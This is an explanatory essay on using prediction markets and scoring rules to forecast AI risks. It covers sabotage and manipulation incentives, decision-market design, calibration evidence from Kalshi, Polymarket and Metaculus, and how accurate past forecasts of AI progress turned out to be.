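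A larger subsidy raises the reward for sabotage in proportion. If a sponsor risks $5,200 on a rare event to make an hour's reading worth an expert's time, anyone who causes the event can win the same $5,200. To offer that reward to honest researchers but not to saboteurs, the sponsor must control who may trade.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies a company whose employees bet on whether a project will succeed and can each spend effort to raise or lower the log-odds of success. Employees work toward the outcome they have bet on, so those who bet on success and those who bet on failure cancel out much of each other's effort.

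Traders' opposing efforts to change the outcome do not usually cancel out completely. In the model, an employee increases her effort until the cost of a little more equals the gap between her belief and the price, divided by her risk aversion. Suppose Tara and Umar, who are equally risk-averse, bet on an AI incident. After allowing for each other's efforts, Tara puts the probability at 20% and Umar at 2%. The price is then 6.7%, 13.3 percentage points below her belief and 4.7 points above his. If the cost of effort grows with its square, she works almost three times as hard to cause the incident as he does to prevent it.

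Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two equally cautious traders who can influence an event will, on balance, make it more likely whenever its price is below 50%. A market on a rare accident would therefore raise the risk of that accident. The proof assumes that causing harm is as easy as preventing it and that employees care only about money and effort. Most engineers would refuse to cause an accident for any sum a prediction market could pay, so the result is more worrying for missed deadlines than for disasters. The model also doesn't estimate how large the effect would be in a real company.

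### What it costs to remove the incentive

A scoring rule can also reward sabotage. Suppose a ministry pays a forecaster $1,000 times one minus her Brier loss. If she honestly reports a 5% chance of an incident, she expects $952.50. If she instead forecasts 100% and causes the incident, she receives $1,000.

The ministry can reverse the incentive by paying her an extra $1,000 if no incident happens. At a 5% risk, her expected pay is then $1,902.50, compared with $1,000 if she causes the incident. Any increase in the risk lowers her expected pay. The bonus does not depend on her forecast, so an honest forecast still maximizes her expected pay.

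Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call such schemes principal-aligned, where the principal is the organiser. They work out which proper scoring rules have this property, and find that with n participants a principal-aligned scheme can cost the organiser on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. The ministry, for example, has to offer its bonus to all two hundred researchers because any of them might be able to cause an incident, and the bonuses cost $190,000 on average if the risk is 5%. The maximum loss of Hanson's market maker, by contrast, is the same for two traders as for two hundred. Shi and colleagues find a similar cost when there are limits on what participants can do.

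A ministry could save money by inviting only forecasters who cannot affect the outcome, but these forecasters often know less. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models a market in which some of the people who decide the outcome trade and others might not. It finds two types of equilibrium, and which one arises depends on how likely these people are to trade. An organiser who does not know whether the people in charge of a release are trading therefore cannot be sure how to interpret the price.

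### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003, the American government abandoned its best-known prediction market over fears of this kind. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing to open the Policy Analysis Market, where people would bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Sample contracts on its website included one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded.

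Critics of the market thought it was wrong to profit from murder and feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. Hanson, who had helped design it, replied that the stakes would have been far too small to reward a terrorist and that attacks were never its main subject. He was probably right about the incentives, since anyone planning a major attack could already make much more by betting against airline shares.

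His reply is less reassuring for AI contracts that pay out on small acts. An engineer who delays a release by a day risks little and may harm nobody, so a profit of a few thousand dollars could be enough to tempt them. An organiser can reduce the temptation by asking about outcomes that no single trader can easily change, such as the average result of forty tests run by different laboratories. The organiser can also cap each person's stake, although this makes the price less reliable.

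### When the forecast itself changes the outcome

A forecaster may be able to change the outcome just by announcing a forecast. Suppose investors stay calm if she gives an AI company a 20% chance of collapse, and the true chance is then 20%. If she says 90%, they panic and the true chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are correct, but her expected Brier loss is 0.16 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because a near-certain event is easier to predict, so she scores better by starting the panic. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward such manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it.

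In other cases, no forecast can be right. Suppose a new model has a 12% chance of causing a serious incident within a year if its developer releases it, and a 3% chance if the developer keeps it for internal use. A ministry promises to block the release if a prediction market puts the risk above 10%. At a price of 12%, the ministry will block it, so the right price is 3%. But at 3%, the ministry will allow it, so the right price is 12%.

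Decision markets, which Hanson has advocated since the 1990s, avoid this circularity by having traders forecast the outcome of each action separately. The ministry opens one market on whether an incident will happen if the model is released and another on whether one will happen if the model is held back. Once the ministry has decided, it refunds every bet in the market for the action it did not take.

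Because of the refund, traders can ignore what happens if their market's condition isn't met. A trader who buys a contract in the release market at 12 cents gains 88 cents if the ministry releases the model and it causes an incident, and loses 12 cents if it is released and causes none. If the ministry holds the model back, she gets her 12 cents back. She breaks even on average if a released model has a 12% chance of causing an incident, however likely the release is. The ministry can therefore compare the two markets' estimates of 12% and 3%.

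The refund also makes it less profitable to study actions that the ministry will probably reject. If the release has only a 1% chance of going ahead, a trader who correctly raises a price from 10% to 20% can expect to earn about four cents instead of the usual $4.44. The price for such an action may therefore be out of date or carelessly set.

### Why choosing by price can reward a lie

Suppose the ministry always takes the action with the lower price. The release market stands at 10% and the hold-back market at 5%. Vera, the last person to trade, knows that the hold-back price is right but that the true risk of a release is 30%.

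If Vera honestly raises the release price to 30%, the ministry holds the model back and refunds her bet, so she earns nothing. But if she also raises the hold-back price to 31%, releasing the model looks slightly safer, so the ministry releases it. It refunds her false bet on holding back, so the lie costs her nothing, and her accurate bet on the release earns her $15.4 on average. The ministry has accepted a 30% risk instead of the 5% risk of holding the model back.

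The danger is greatest just before the decision, because earlier in the day another trader could have made money by correcting the hold-back price. Closing the market at a random time would make lying riskier but would not entirely remove the incentive to lie.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable when the decision-maker always chooses the action that looks best. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends their result to a more general setting. Under that decision rule, no scoring rule can make an honest forecast for a rejected action score strictly better than a dishonest one, because the action is never taken and the forecast can't be checked against its outcome.

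### Giving every action a chance

The ministry can restore Vera's incentive to be honest by sometimes taking the action that looks worse. Suppose it takes the action with the lower price 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. It also divides all gains and losses by the probability of the action it took, so those on an action that had a 1% chance are multiplied by 100. This offsets the action's rarity, so Vera expects the same from each bet as she would in an ordinary market.

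| How the ministry decides | Vera's expected profit if honest | Vera's expected profit if she lies about holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the lower price | $0 | $15.4 |
| Takes it 99% of the time and adjusts payments | $15.4 | −$5.9 |

Lying now costs the trader $21.3 on average in the hold-back market, more than she earns from the release. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also finds that choosing actions partly at random gives forecasters more reason to be honest about the actions not taken.

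To secure this honesty, the ministry must release a model with a 30% risk once in every hundred such decisions. No minister should agree to that if an incident could kill thousands of people, though it would hardly matter for a choice between two website designs. Traders would also doubt that the minister would go through with the release. If they expect her to cancel it when the lottery selects it, Vera again has an incentive to lie.

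Lowering the probability of the dangerous action increases the possible losses. At 1%, the market maker's maximum loss on a market that opens at 50% grows from $69 to $6,930, and at 0.1% it grows to $69,300. Traders' possible losses grow in the same way, so they need much larger deposits. The method is more practical when the ministry can randomise a less dangerous choice, such as which of two acceptable models gets a trial with a hundred users.

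Randomising is unnecessary if the ministry needs only the better action and an accurate forecast for that action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes a way to get both. The ministry first gives the expert a stake in the result, such as $1,000 if no incident happens. Vera would then expect $950 if the ministry holds the model back and $700 if it releases the model, so she wants the ministry to make the safer choice. If the ministry knows that the two risks differ by at least five percentage points, the wrong choice costs her at least $50. The ministry can then add a bonus of less than $50 for an accurate forecast without giving her a reason to steer the decision. In practice, the ministry would also have to put a value on the benefits of a release, or the expert would always have a reason to oppose it.

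*Joint Scoring Rules* gives competing forecasters scores that always add up to zero. If two forecasters know the same things, steering the ministry towards a predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains. In a simple simulated environment, AI models trained this way did not learn to influence outcomes through their predictions, even when the environment rewarded it. Vera would be harder to stop, because she profited from knowing something the other traders did not.

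### Why a conditional price may not measure an action's effect

Even if everyone trades honestly, the difference between the two prices may not show the effect of a release, because each price also reflects the circumstances in which the ministry would choose the corresponding action. A forecast of disaster "if the law passes" has the same problem.

Suppose 80% of models are sound and 20% have a hidden flaw. Before each decision, the ministry runs a confidential test that usually detects flawed models. Traders know all the figures in the next table but not the test result.

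| | Sound model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ministry releases it | 95% | 10% |
| Risk of an incident if released | 2% | 40% |
| Risk of an incident if held back | 1% | 10% |

Releasing a model raises the risk whether the model is sound or flawed. But 97% of the models the ministry releases are sound, while 82% of those it holds back are flawed. Well-informed traders therefore arrive at prices that wrongly suggest releasing a model lowers the risk.

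| | Release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the decision market | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Risk if the ministry did this with every model | 9.6% | 2.8% |

A minister who compares the prices will conclude that releasing a model cuts the risk by almost two-thirds, when releasing it more than triples the risk. The traders have priced each contract correctly, so more money or more traders would only bring the prices closer to these misleading values.

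Hanson replies that this bias arises only if the decision-maker acts on information that traders lack when they set the final price. If the ministry published its test result first, market prices would be 40% for a release and 10% for holding back if the model were flawed, and 2% and 1% if it were sound. He also recommends announcing when the decision will be made, so that traders know which prices will count, and letting the decision-makers trade. Their bets would bring the confidential result into the price, but Kalshi's rule against insiders forbids such bets. Allowing them would also let officials profit from decisions they control.

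Hanson's other remedy is to make a small share of decisions at random. The ministry could decide one case in twenty by coin flip and refund all bets in the other nineteen. Since a coin flip gives flawed and sound models the same chance of release, the prices would move to 9.6% and 2.8%, the true risks of the two policies. The ministry would release a flawed model because of a coin flip in one case in 200, which may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives bad advice but not for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

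The ministry could instead promise to follow the prices and ignore its private test. This would also remove the bias, but the ministry would lose its best evidence. It would also have to mean what it promised. Suppose a minister says she will release every model but keeps the right to stop any that fail the test, and traders expect her to stop nine out of ten flawed models. The release price will then be 2.9%, which makes releases look safe only because traders expect her to stop most of the dangerous ones.

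## How accurate have incentivised forecasts about AI been?

A market can forecast badly even if it is free of insiders, saboteurs and misleading conditions. We can check its accuracy by comparing its past prices with what happened. AI questions allow far fewer of these comparisons than markets on elections, sport and cryptocurrency, so much of the evidence has to come from markets on other subjects.

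### How closely prices match outcomes

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early online exchange. They focused on markets that ran for about a month or longer, because organisations usually need forecasts that far ahead. Unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied, and likely events happened more often.

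| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | How often it happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Bettors call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias. It was stronger when more than 100 days remained, which Page and Clemen expected because traders forgo interest while their money is tied up. Their explanation does not fit prices very close to $0 or $1, which seemed about right even though forgone interest should distort them most. They suggest that the few people who trade at such prices may have motives other than profit.

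Prices on the exchanges that AI forecasts now depend on show the same bias towards 50%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The main measure is a slope, the number by which one must multiply the log-odds of a price to match how often the events happened. Prices are calibrated when the slope is 1 and too close to 50% when it is higher. On Kalshi, the slope averaged over subjects and trade sizes rises from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closes to 1.32 more than a month before.

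The next table shows probabilities corrected with Kalshi's slopes for trades made more than a month ahead, assuming that contracts on a subject have no general lean towards yes or no.

| Subject | Slope | What a price of 10 cents means | What a price of 70 cents means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1.74 | 2.1% | 81% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 2.2% | 81% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 4.7% | 76% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 4.8% | 76% |
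| Finance | 1.20 | 6.7% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 10.8% | 69% |

The table has no row for AI, and the correction depends heavily on which row is used instead. A contract on an AI law presumably belongs with politics and one on an AI company's revenue with finance, so a price of 10 cents could imply a 2% chance for the first and 7% for the second. The Polymarket contract on an American AI safety bill once stood at 23%. Kalshi's slope for politics would reduce that to 11%, and Polymarket's own average slope of 1.45 would reduce it to 15%. But forecasters on Metaculus, who tie up no money, gave 21% to a similar though broader question, so the correction may go too far.

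Le also found that large political trades on Kalshi took place at worse-calibrated prices than small ones, with a calibration slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This counts somewhat against the idea that the best-informed people stake the most, although the difference was not reliable on Polymarket. Roughly half of the variation in slopes may be statistical noise. The study leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so it provides no evidence about prices near 1 cent, where many contracts on disasters would trade.

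*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Across all purchases below 10 cents, buyers would have lost 19 cents of every dollar, though the margin of error includes no loss at all. Even a loss of that size reflects only a small error in probability, because the paper's figures imply that the average contract in this group cost about 1.2 cents and that slightly under 1% of them paid out.

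The estimated bias on Polymarket also depends on the method of averaging. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, so one event might contain a dozen contracts on which company will have the best AI model. Buyers of long shots lost 6.3% if every contract counts equally but gained 4.1% if every event does, because contracts that shared an event with many others did worse.

The category nearest to AI is "Tech", with 3,656 resolved contracts. Buyers of long shots in this category lost 20.7% on average when each contract is weighted equally, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6% loss to a 36% loss. When purchases are pooled, the loss was 18.9% and the interval includes zero. These losses are close to the average loss from paying 5 cents for a contract on an event with a 4% chance. If AI contracts resemble the rest of the category, those with low prices are somewhat overpriced, but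 by much less than the slope for politics would suggest.

### Markets against scored polls

Calibration alone does not show that trading is the best way to combine opinions. Testing that requires putting the same questions to traders and to people who state probabilities. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, made this comparison with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned people either to a market with an order book, which ranked traders by earnings, or to a poll, which ranked forecasters by Brier score. Some poll participants worked alone and others in teams.

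In both seasons, the market's prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll's forecasts. But Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the poll's teams of up to 15 people produced the most accurate forecasts of all when an algorithm combined their answers using each person's track record. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, said that in theory markets "should 'always win'".

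The result suggests that much of a market's advantage over a plain average comes from weighting, which does not require trading. A market gives more influence to people who are confident and to people who have made money. An organiser who keeps scores can give more influence to good forecasters directly, without anyone having to find a betting partner. The experiment does not show how much of the teams' success came from sharing information and how much from the algorithm, but an organiser could use either without a market.

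*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, separated the effect of the forecasting system from that of the people in it. It drew on 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from the same tournament, according to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*. Small groups of forecasters with excellent records were more accurate than larger ordinary crowds, whereas markets and team polls were about equally accurate, so choosing the right forecasters mattered more than choosing between trading and scoring.

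Both findings are hard to apply to AI. Few people have answered many AI questions that have since resolved, so there are few track records to weight by. An organiser can instead use forecasters' records on other subjects, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did when it recruited superforecasters. Its results show how well that worked.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. One was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

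| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters, whom the organisers had chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, underestimated it more. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. This may be partly because the specialists were less accurate on some questions about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram,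 while the specialists had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

The specialists in both fields expected faster change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may reflect knowledge of the subject, but people who expect rapid progress in whatever they study would have produced the same pattern.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. A ministry that pays for AI forecasts should therefore compare them with an extension of the trend in existing data, which costs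 nothing.

### Other records on AI

An earlier series of forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which several groups predicted AI's scores on tests such as MATH. The true scores fell far into the upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction site, were furthest off, while Metaculus' crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

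By 2025, at least one group of forecasters had largely corrected this error. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict how far AI would have advanced by the end of the year. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

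| Question | Starting value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
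| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five forecasts of test scores, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Although they were more convinced than most people of AI's importance, they expected AI revenue only to double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold, even allowing for an outdated starting figure in the survey. They also expected the public to worry more than it did.

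The survey's questions on danger asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official ratings of the risks from its models.

| Risk | Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

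The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If OpenAI had left its rating for weapons unchanged, the score would have been a respectable 0.12, so the result depends heavily on one company's decision. That decision also depended on more than the danger itself. Some respondents had lowered their forecasts because they thought OpenAI would be reluctant to announce a higher risk. Epoch AI thinks the larger error was underestimating how much a model could help people without expert training to make such weapons.

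Metaculus has a longer record on AI. In an early analysis, its staff counted 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on subjects from export bans to the capabilities of new systems, and 88 that asked for a number or a date. Its "Community Prediction" is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Its "Metaculus Prediction" also gives more weight to forecasters with good records and moves the result away from 50%, because averages of cautious forecasts tend to be too cautious.

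| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (a similar score) |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed guess | 0.250 | 0.172 |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |

Lower scores are better. A critic had called the yes-or-no forecasts "near chance", and the staff correctly replied that a score of 0.207 is better than that. But always answering 50% is easy to beat. If 29% of the questions had resolved as yes, a forecaster who knew only that figure and gave it every time would have scored 0.206. The adjustments that helped with yes-or-no questions did not help with questions about numbers and dates. One of the analysts explained that the crowd had already been overconfident on the worst of these questions, so making its forecasts more extreme increased the error.

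The record is too short to show whether Metaculus is well calibrated on AI. Its staff simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd answering the same 64 questions, and that crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They concluded that they could neither claim good calibration nor rule it out.

### What the expert panel's forecasts can show so far

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began only in the summer of 2025, and many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040, so it has produced many more forecasts than results. There are signs that its members are repeating the error of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes the panel's low median forecasts for a hard programming test and cites the institute's earlier finding that people had underestimated AI on such tests. It argues that recent results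 suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress again. This is a judgement about the trend, as the question doesn't resolve until 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel predicted a score of at least 60% by then, so some members may prove right even if the median is wrong.

The panel also answers some questions more than once. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat of a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. A change in the median between two waves does not by itself show a mistake, because an expert who moves from 30% to 50% after a year of surprising news may have been well calibrated both times. But if she revises upwards year after year, she could have foreseen the next revision and should have made it already. Two waves are too few to show such a pattern.

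AI systems now compete with people on some forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system ranks above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, and that 17 entries rank above them on a preliminary table for questions based on published data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had earlier objected to the institute's account of a LEAP survey on when AI would match superforecasters, saying that the full report was less bullish than the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. A high rank on ForecastBench is evidence of general forecasting skill, but superforecasters have that skill and still underestimated AI in 2022.

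### How many separate mistakes?

The forecasters' misses on the tournament's four AI questions may count as only one failure, because a forecaster who did not foresee how quickly language models would improve would have missed on all four.

The difference matters when we use the results to choose between the groups. If the questions were unrelated, the chance of all four outcomes would be the product of their separate probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the specialists'. The results would then favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. At the other extreme, a single cause might drive all four outcomes, so that any progress fast enough to win the gold medal would also produce the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%, and the results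 would favour the specialists by less than 4 to 1.

The true figure is probably closer to the second, since the same kind of model produced all four results. Similarly, Polymarket's 4,308 traded "Tech" contracts belong to only 1,016 events, and separate events can share a cause, such as the release of one unusually good model. Analysts who treat each contract as an independent test will be much too sure of their findings.

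Organisers also choose questions that they know how to resolve. They can look up a published test score, but people would still be arguing years later about whether AI had made a country less secure. Results from the 2025 survey suggest that this selection makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, because they did better on test scores than on risk, revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI thinks that they had less good data to extrapolate from on the last three. Even less good data exists on loss of control over AI.

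### What a few results say about a 1% risk

Suppose an expert gives each of ten unrelated AI accidents a 1% probability, and none of them happens. The next table shows the probability that no accidents happen at different levels of true risk, for ten possible accidents and for a hundred.

| True probability of each accident | None of 10 happens | None of 100 happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
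| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% |

Suppose an expert gives each of ten accidents a 1% chance, and none of them happens. That outcome is likely if she is right, but it is even more likely if she has overstated the risk tenfold, and it would happen about a third of the time if she has understated it tenfold. We would need about 255 unrelated questions on which nothing happened to favour 0.1% over 1% by ten to one. If the ten accidents all depended on the same flaw in the same model, the ten results would count as one, and a true risk of 10% would still produce no accidents 90% of the time.

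There is only one question about extinction. The tournament's median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause it by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.4%. If people are still alive in 2100, the superforecasters will have assigned 99.6% to the actual outcome and the specialists 97%. That ratio of 1.03 to 1 is almost no evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate.

An average accuracy score can hide this problem. As long as no disaster happens, a forecaster who gives every disaster a 0.1% chance and one who gives 3% will both have excellent Brier scores, which differ by less than 0.001 on each question. The rule that predicts no change did well in the tournament for much the same reason, and it would give no warning of a catastrophe.

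### Does accuracy on near questions carry over to catastrophe?

If people who forecast the next few years well also judged distant risks well, a ministry could identify the best forecasters now and trust what they say about 2100. Nobody can test this directly until the distant questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a weaker test, which found that the tournament's most accurate participants did not share a view about long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

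The short-run record gives no reason to prefer high or low estimates of AI risk. It also does not prove that skill at short-run questions is useless for long-run ones, because 38 related questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and estimates of AI risk were 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates would then be 0.15, which a sample of 169 people could barely distinguish from zero.

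The 2025 survey supports the same conclusion. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at everything would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. People who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what they mean.

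The specialists were less wrong about AI's progress, which is some reason to trust their higher estimate of extinction more, since faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But the estimate also depends on questions that none of the four tests addresses: whether AI systems will have harmful aims, whether developers and governments will notice, and whether people can stop a system that misbehaves.

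More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made another large error in the same direction, though the outcome also depends on one man's judgement. The institute plans to check again whether accuracy over five to eight years correlates with any particular view of extinction risk.

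### Has payment made AI forecasts more accurate?

We cannot tell from these records whether payment made forecasts more accurate, because none of them compares paid forecasters with similar unpaid ones. The tournament offered money to all its specialists and superforecasters. They were 1.82 standard deviations more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but they also differed in knowledge, experience and the months they spent on the subject. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people to two ways of competing for a good rank, rather than to payment or no payment.

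In Karger and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the closest thing to a proper test of incentives, prizes for accuracy improved forecasts of matters such as COVID-19 cases and the price of oil. No comparable trial on AI questions appears to have been published. Payment might matter less for AI questions, since the people who made the largest errors in 2022 had every reason to get the answer right and saw the trend, but did not believe it would continue.
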